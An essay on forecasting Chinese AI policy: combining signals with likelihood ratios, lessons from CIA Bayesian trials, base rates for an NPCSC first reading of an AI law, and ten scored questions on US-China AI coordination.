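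Most other questions about Chinese AI concern what the country's laboratories can do. In response to dschwarz and Aldred's (2023) question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, Metaculus users gave a probability of 83 percent. It resolved yes in May 2024, for a Brier score of 0.03. On a question about Chinese research papers on AI, forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave 73 percent to an outcome that happened, for a score of 0.07. These are good scores, but counting papers requires no insight into what officials intend. RAND has since closed its platform, which had scored 298 of the 409 questions it published.

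## Combining signals into a calibrated forecast

Public platforms have scored almost no questions on Chinese AI policy, so forecasters who want a track record there have to write their own questions and keep the scores. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline and resolution criteria.
2. Find a base rate for similar events and adjust it to the time left.
3. List the signals, including those that point the other way.
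4. Estimate a likelihood ratio for each signal, asking how often it appears when nothing follows.
5. Merge signals that come from the same source.
6. Multiply the starting odds by the remaining likelihood ratios and state the result as a probability.
7. Update on fixed dates.
8. Score the forecast when the question resolves.

Much of this comes from experiments the CIA began in the late 1960s, in which analysts judged single pieces of evidence and a formula combined them.

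### The CIA's trials

In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six CIA analysts then estimated the probability of an attack in two ways. Their starting estimates on 30 August ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Each week in September they gave a new estimate by intuition. They also listed the week's relevant events, such as the absence of a Soviet call-up of reserves, and estimated how probable each event was if an attack was coming and if it was not. A version of the odds formula combined these probabilities into a second estimate.

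For five of the six analysts, the formula's estimates stayed below the intuitive ones all month, and they were more accurate because no attack came. But any method that lowered the estimates would have been more accurate than intuition that month. The sixth analyst, who had started at 85 percent, got higher estimates from the formula than by intuition.

Fisk valued the formula mainly because it recorded how the analysts reasoned. For example, it showed that the sixth analyst thought the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing was irrelevant, while a colleague took the visit as strong evidence against war.

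The CIA later used the method in regular reports on possible wars in Vietnam, between Moscow and Beijing, and in the Middle East. According to Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, the method's only successes were predictions that nothing would happen, because none of these wars broke out during the reporting period. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* explains that better evidence about the method is hard to get because tests on current events seldom include a surprise, and tests on past crises risk being biased by hindsight.

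### Writing the question

Fisk's article also shows why the question needs careful wording. It describes the event the analysts were forecasting as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, as a major offensive and as a nuclear attack. The differences between these descriptions didn't matter because the Soviet Union did none of these things. If it had carried out a conventional raid on one Chinese nuclear site, the analysts could not have agreed on who was right.

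A question about the AI law can avoid this problem by asking whether the NPCSC will give a draft AI law a first reading by 31 December 2027. It resolves yes if Xinhua or the legislature's website reports that an NPCSC session held after 5 December 2026 considered, for the first time, a bill whose main subject is AI, whatever its title. Neither a ministry's draft for comment nor an AI chapter in another law counts. The second exclusion matters because lawmakers were already reviewing a traffic bill with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

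Official reports usually settle such questions. Xinhua's *China's top legislature to review draft law on Antarctic activities, environmental protection* (2026) announced the bill's third review and gave the months of the first two. But Xinhua does not always number the readings. Its August report called one bill's review a "first reading" and gave no number for the traffic bill, so resolution criteria should not depend on the phrase "first reading".

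### Estimating the likelihood ratios

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 percent chance, or odds of 0.43, that an AI bill gets a first reading by the end of 2027, and then considers the State Council's May 2026 promise of faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI. The hard part is estimating how often such a promise appears when no first reading follows in time. Zlotnick noticed that analysts often treat "it won't happen" as a single possibility when it contains several, and here a bill could arrive after 2027 or officials could drop the idea.

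With invented numbers, the promise might appear in 60 percent of cases where the reading comes in time, 50 percent where it comes later, and 10 percent where officials drop the law. If the last two outcomes are equally likely, the promise appears in 30 percent of cases without a timely reading, so the likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. This raises the odds to 0.86 and the probability to 46 percent. A forecaster who overlooked late readings and compared 60 with 10 would get a ratio of 6 and a probability of 72 percent.

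Other signals should have a likelihood ratio near 1. Delegates to the National People's Congress keep proposing an AI law regardless of what officials plan. Xinhua reported that the NPCSC removed Li Lecheng as industry minister on 6 November 2026, but ministers lose their jobs whether or not an AI law is coming.

The NPCSC's choice of verbs is more informative. According to CGTN's (2026) summary of its March 2026 work report, the NPCSC promised to "make" a law on cross-border corruption, "advance the formulation" of one on Antarctica, and "strengthen research" on AI legislation. It adopted the first two laws by 6 November. Two successes are too few to estimate a ratio, but they suggest that the weaker verb for AI counts against an early first reading.

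Critics of the CIA's method complained, correctly, that likelihood ratios are guesses. Zlotnick replied that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, but less visibly. Written ratios let a colleague find and challenge the guess that matters. They don't make that guess more accurate, though, and 46 percent looks more precise than the reasoning behind it. If the true ratio for the May promise could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4, the forecast could range from 34 to 63 percent. Forecasters should publish that range with their single figure.

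### Signals that share a source

The NDRC repeated the May promise on 31 July and 3 November. A forecaster who treats the three statements as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplies the odds by eight and gets 77 percent.

The wording suggests that the State Council's plan and the NDRC's later remarks reflect a single decision. The plan, as quoted in Legal Daily, promises a comprehensive law, then calls for better legislation on "data, computing power, algorithms" and important uses of AI. Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC went through the same subjects in the same order at the November press conference, according to Caixin. An official working under a published plan will repeat it whether or not a bill is about to go to lawmakers.

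The correct ratio for a second signal is its probability if the event is coming divided by its probability if it is not, given in both cases that the first signal has already appeared. If officials repeat a published promise 90 percent of the time whether or not a bill is close, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 46 percent. If they repeat it 90 percent of the time when a bill is close and 75 percent otherwise, the ratio is 1.2, and two such repetitions raise the forecast to 55 percent, well below 77 percent.

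| How the forecaster counts the signals | Probability | Brier score if the reading happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure only | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| One signal, or three that echo one decision | 46% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Three independent signals | 77% | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The overconfident forecast scores best if the reading happens, so a single result can make a mistake look good. But if the true chance is 46 percent, forecasting 77 percent instead of 46 worsens the Brier score by (0.77 − 0.46)², or about 0.10, on average.

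The CIA's analysts dealt with overlapping evidence by hand. When one listed a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions and another listed war-related contacts between the two countries' officials, Fisk's master list combined them into one item. Schweitzer's participants were told to rate only one of any set of overlapping items. Counting such items once would also help outsiders who read several newsletters on Chinese AI policy, since the newsletters often cover the same official text.

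Repetition helps when the first report is doubtful. For example, Bloomberg made the leak about the order on Nvidia's chips more credible by reporting it from its own sources. The State Council published its May promise, so nobody needs further evidence that it made one.

### Using the real completion rates

The 30 percent starting figure was only an illustration. In the last full legislative term, lawmakers reviewed 75 percent of the top-priority projects in the five-year plan. A forecaster who started from that figure would reach 86 percent after one signal and 96 percent after three independent ones. If no first reading took place, those forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.73 and 0.92.

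This misuses the base rate, because 75 percent covers a whole five-year term. The current term began in March 2023, so 45 of its 60 months had passed by early December 2026, and the question covers the next 13. If first reviews are spread evenly over a term, lawmakers reach 56.25 percent of such projects by month 45 and 72.5 percent by month 58. For a project still waiting at month 45, the chance of a first review in the next 13 months is

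(0.725 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625) = 0.37.

The same calculation for second-tier projects, whose rate over the whole term was 30 percent, gives 8 percent.

| Base rate, adjusted to the time left | Before any signal | After one signal with ratio 2 | Brier score if the reading happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category I projects | 37% | 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Category II projects | 8% | 15% | 0.71 | 0.02 |

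The choice between the two rows affects the forecast more than the May promise does. The AI law is not a named project in either category, so a forecaster might weight the two rates equally, starting at 23 percent and rising to 37 percent after the May promise. The NPCSC's plan came out on the same day as the State Council's and used essentially the same cautious sentence on AI as the year before. If that sentence would appear in 60 percent of cases where a reading is coming in time and 85 percent of cases where it isn't, its likelihood ratio is about 0.7. This lowers the forecast to about 30 percent, a reasonable estimate for December 2026.

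The base rate for a Chinese AI law rests on few cases, because China has never passed one and the completion rates come from a single legislative term. Borrowing a rate from a larger class, such as all planned Chinese laws, usually beats guessing. But AI laws may not fit that class, and forecasters cannot calculate whether AI legislation is unusually slow.

### Planted signals

The calculation so far assumes that officials did not choose the signal to mislead. This is reasonable for a domestic legislative plan but not for some messages to foreigners. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that Beijing has secretly paused the training of its largest models, and then a leak reports a pause. If such a leak appears in 60 percent of cases with a real pause and 15 percent of cases without one, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the forecast rises to 31 percent. If Beijing would also plant the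 leak in 30 percent of the remaining cases without a pause, the leak would appear in 40.5 percent of all cases without one. The ratio then falls to about 1.5, and the forecast rises to only 14 percent.

A government can also weaken a genuine signal by repeating it when it does not intend to act. Egypt mobilised reservists and held exercises near the Suez Canal several times in 1973 before it attacked Israel that October, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final preparations for another exercise. An analyst who had carefully counted how often such preparations led to nothing would have given them a likelihood ratio close to 1 just before the real attack. Such counts are reliable only while the government does not know, or does not care, that outsiders are keeping them.

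The best defence against deception is evidence that the government does not control or would find hard to fake. Nvidia's sales reports were a better check on Beijing's chip orders than another anonymous source would have been. Forecasters can also ask who gains if outsiders believe a signal, and give it less weight if the government does. But a pause in AI training may leave no trace that outsiders can check, and a forecaster who suspects deception everywhere will also dismiss honest offers. Where a government has both the motive and the means to deceive, the forecast should stay close to the base rate.

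### Updating, publishing and scoring

Legislative sessions are natural dates for updating the AI law forecast. The NPCSC held six in 2025, according to Changhao Wei, and at that pace it would hold about seven more by the deadline. A 30 percent chance over seven sessions is about 5 percent per session. If four sessions pass without a bill, the forecast for the remaining three should fall to about 14 percent by the end of June 2027, even without other news. Schweitzer suggested treating the passage of time as a separate piece of evidence when a question has a fixed date.

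Older signals also deserve less weight. Zlotnick's example was Moscow's 1962 assurance that its military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, which could not bind Soviet leaders forever. The State Council's promise of May 2026 will likewise deserve less weight by the summer of 2027 unless the next annual plan repeats it. If that plan instead lists an AI bill for submission, the forecaster should restart from the 75 percent rate for scheduled bills and drop the 2026 statements, since the new entry would already reflect them. Schweitzer adds that no signal should get a probability of zero under either hypothesis, because no later evidence could then raise that hypothesis's probability above zero.

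A published forecast can change the event it describes. If analysts announce that talks on AI have a 5 percent chance of success, officials may send junior delegates, making failure more likely. Zlotnick saw a related problem in President Kennedy's public warnings against missiles in Cuba. Kennedy meant the warnings to prevent the missiles, but an analyst reading them mechanically might have taken them as a sign that missiles were coming.

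Forecasters can deposit a dated forecast with a third party and reveal it after the outcome. This keeps the forecast from influencing the outcome it is scored on, but nobody can use it to make decisions before then. Forecasters can instead publish conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a second round of talks if both governments name a lead agency by March. These suggest a step officials could take, but a government might then take it only because outsiders had called it a good sign.

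Analysts can distort forecasts too. Some of Schweitzer's participants adjusted their ratings to steer the result when their names appeared beside their forecasts. The CIA stopped identifying individuals in the main chart and gave them a separate, signed chart for their hunches. A public track record needs names, so forecasters should also publish the ratios behind each forecast to make steering easier to spot.

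Scores from a handful of questions are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70 percent to each of ten independent events will see five or fewer of them happen about 15 percent of the time, and might then look badly overconfident. Forecasters can collect results faster by adding short questions on draft rules and NPCSC sessions. But skill at predicting when a draft will become final may not carry over to predicting whether China will accept limits on its most powerful models.

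### Breaking up a vague question

The question "Will China accept limits on frontier AI?" has no deadline and no agreed meaning of "accept" or "limits". More precise questions are easier to score but often too narrow to be interesting. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* describes Good Judgment's solution, the question cluster, which is a set of precise questions that together bear on the larger one. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports that Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock recommended using such clusters as early signs of which future scenario is unfolding.

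In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) wrote three scenarios for relations between the United States and China over the following five years, which differed in how tense relations were and how well the AI industry did. They broke each scenario into near-term predictors, chose something measurable for each, and asked a crowd to forecast the measurements. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published this work, used a similar method on relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and interviewed people involved to find out which smaller questions mattered.

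A question can be precise and still tell forecasters nothing about the larger one. The value of information measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. For a probability x, uncertainty is the entropy

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x),

which is 1 bit at 50 percent and zero at certainty. Let p be the current forecast for the large question and q the chance that the smaller question resolves yes. Let p₁ and p₀ be the forecasts for the large question after a yes and after a no. Then

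value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)].

Suppose the large question is whether, by the end of 2030, China will have a binding rule or agreement in force that forbids training or releasing AI models above a stated size or capability. A forecaster starts with a probability of 10 percent. The figures below are invented, and each smaller question has a deadline of the end of 2027.

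| Smaller question | Chance of yes | Large forecast if yes | Large forecast if no | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Xi repeat that AI must stay under human control? | 95% | 10.2% | 6.2% | 0.0007 |
| Will the CAC publish a draft rule that requires tests for loss of control? | 20% | 26% | 6% | 0.042 |
| Will Beijing and Washington publish a binding limit on AI models? | 0.5% | 90% | 9.6% | 0.013 |

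The question about the CAC is, on average, about 60 times as informative as the one about Xi, who will almost certainly repeat himself. A published limit would nearly settle the matter, but one is so unlikely by 2027 that asking about it is less informative on average than asking about the CAC.

In each row, the two later forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer, average 10 percent, the same as the current forecast. Forecasters can use this to check their numbers. Someone who says 10 percent now, 26 percent after a yes and 12 percent after a no has made a mistake, because the current forecast can't be lower than both later ones.

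In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 24 people, mostly AI experts, which plausible events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight strong forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the extinction question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But there were only eight raters, the method took a lot of work, and nobody can yet know whether the raters will change their minds as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the four most informative near-term indicators online, paired with the extinction question, so that anyone can make the same conditional forecasts.

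Actual changes of belief are better evidence than predicted ones. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) asked eight AI models to write smaller questions for 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the market price moved when each smaller question resolved. Questions from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a random moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Newer models may do better.

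Small differences in a question's wording had large effects. One question about the jewels stolen from the Louvre was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while another also required charges. The market moved by 0.135 bits at the arrests but by only 0.002 bits at the charges four days later, when traders had already absorbed the news. GPT-5.4 often generated questions about announcements and expressions of intent rather than concrete acts. Its questions coincided with price movements but did little to help other models forecast the final outcome.

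Chinese AI policy has no comparable market, so a small group would have to record its own forecasts before and after learning the answer to each question. If the CAC published the draft rule and the group raised its forecast only from 10 to 11 percent, either the question was less informative than the group had thought or its members were updating too little. They could review the ratios they had written down to find out which.

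AI models can draft such questions, but people need to check them. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* describes asking four chatbots for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations. Russia can veto Security Council action, and a question whose answer is nearly certain has almost no value of information.

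### Ten questions on international AI coordination

The questions below share four rules. Only events after 5 December 2026 count. The evidence must be an official text or a statement by a named official, not a report from unnamed sources. If no qualifying evidence is public by the deadline, the answer is no. Two people who made no forecasts judge each answer independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

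| Question | Deadline | What counts as yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will the NPCSC first review an AI law? | 31 Dec 2027 | The criteria given earlier for the worked question |
| Will the United States and China hold another round of AI talks? | 30 June 2027 | Both governments report that their officials met to discuss AI and give the date. Meetings between the two presidents do not count. |
| Will either government use the AI incident channel? | 31 Dec 2027 | Either government says that it sent a message about a real incident. Drills do not count. |
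| Will Beijing confirm the understanding on military AI? | 31 Dec 2027 | A Chinese government website says both countries agree that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Statements only about nuclear weapons do not count. |
| Will the two countries test a model together? | 31 Dec 2027 | An American federal agency and either a Chinese state body or CnAISDA publish joint test results for a named model. |
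| Will the CAC require tests for loss of control? | 31 Dec 2027 | A draft or final measure obliges developers to test whether a model can evade shutdown or copy itself without permission. Voluntary standards do not count. |
| Will China license exports of its strongest AI technology? | 30 June 2027 | The Commerce Ministry's final control list requires a licence to export technology for models above a stated size or ability. |
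| Will Washington require tests before release? | 31 Dec 2027 | A federal law or published regulation obliges developers to submit models for government testing before release. Voluntary programmes and orders to one company do not count. |
| Will a G7 country join the World AI Cooperation Organization? | 31 Dec 2027 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States announces that it has signed the founding agreement. |
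| Will the United States and China agree on a binding limit? | 31 Dec 2028 | Both governments publish a text that forbids developers in both countries to train or release models above a stated size or ability. |

None of the ten is about whether a policy is becoming stricter. Even the experts who compared Chinese directives for Chang and colleagues rarely agreed on that, so strangers would probably do no better.

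These rules resolve a question as no if the agreement is secret, so the question set measures what governments are willing to make public and may understate how much they cooperate. Questions about secret decisions would be worse, because the answers would depend on leaks.

Earlier counts give starting probabilities for three of the questions. The AI law starts at about 30 percent. The record of earlier promises suggests about 60 percent for another round of talks, though the confusion over the November round is a reason to go lower. The binding limit should start well below 13 percent, the figure a simple count gives for any one meeting between the presidents, because Trump opposes new guardrails.

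The question about American testing belongs in the set because Beijing is unlikely to accept limits that Washington refuses to put on its own companies. The G7 question may be worth little, since the answer is very likely to be no and that would barely change anyone's view. The forecasters should estimate the value of each of the ten questions before they start and replace any that score close to zero.
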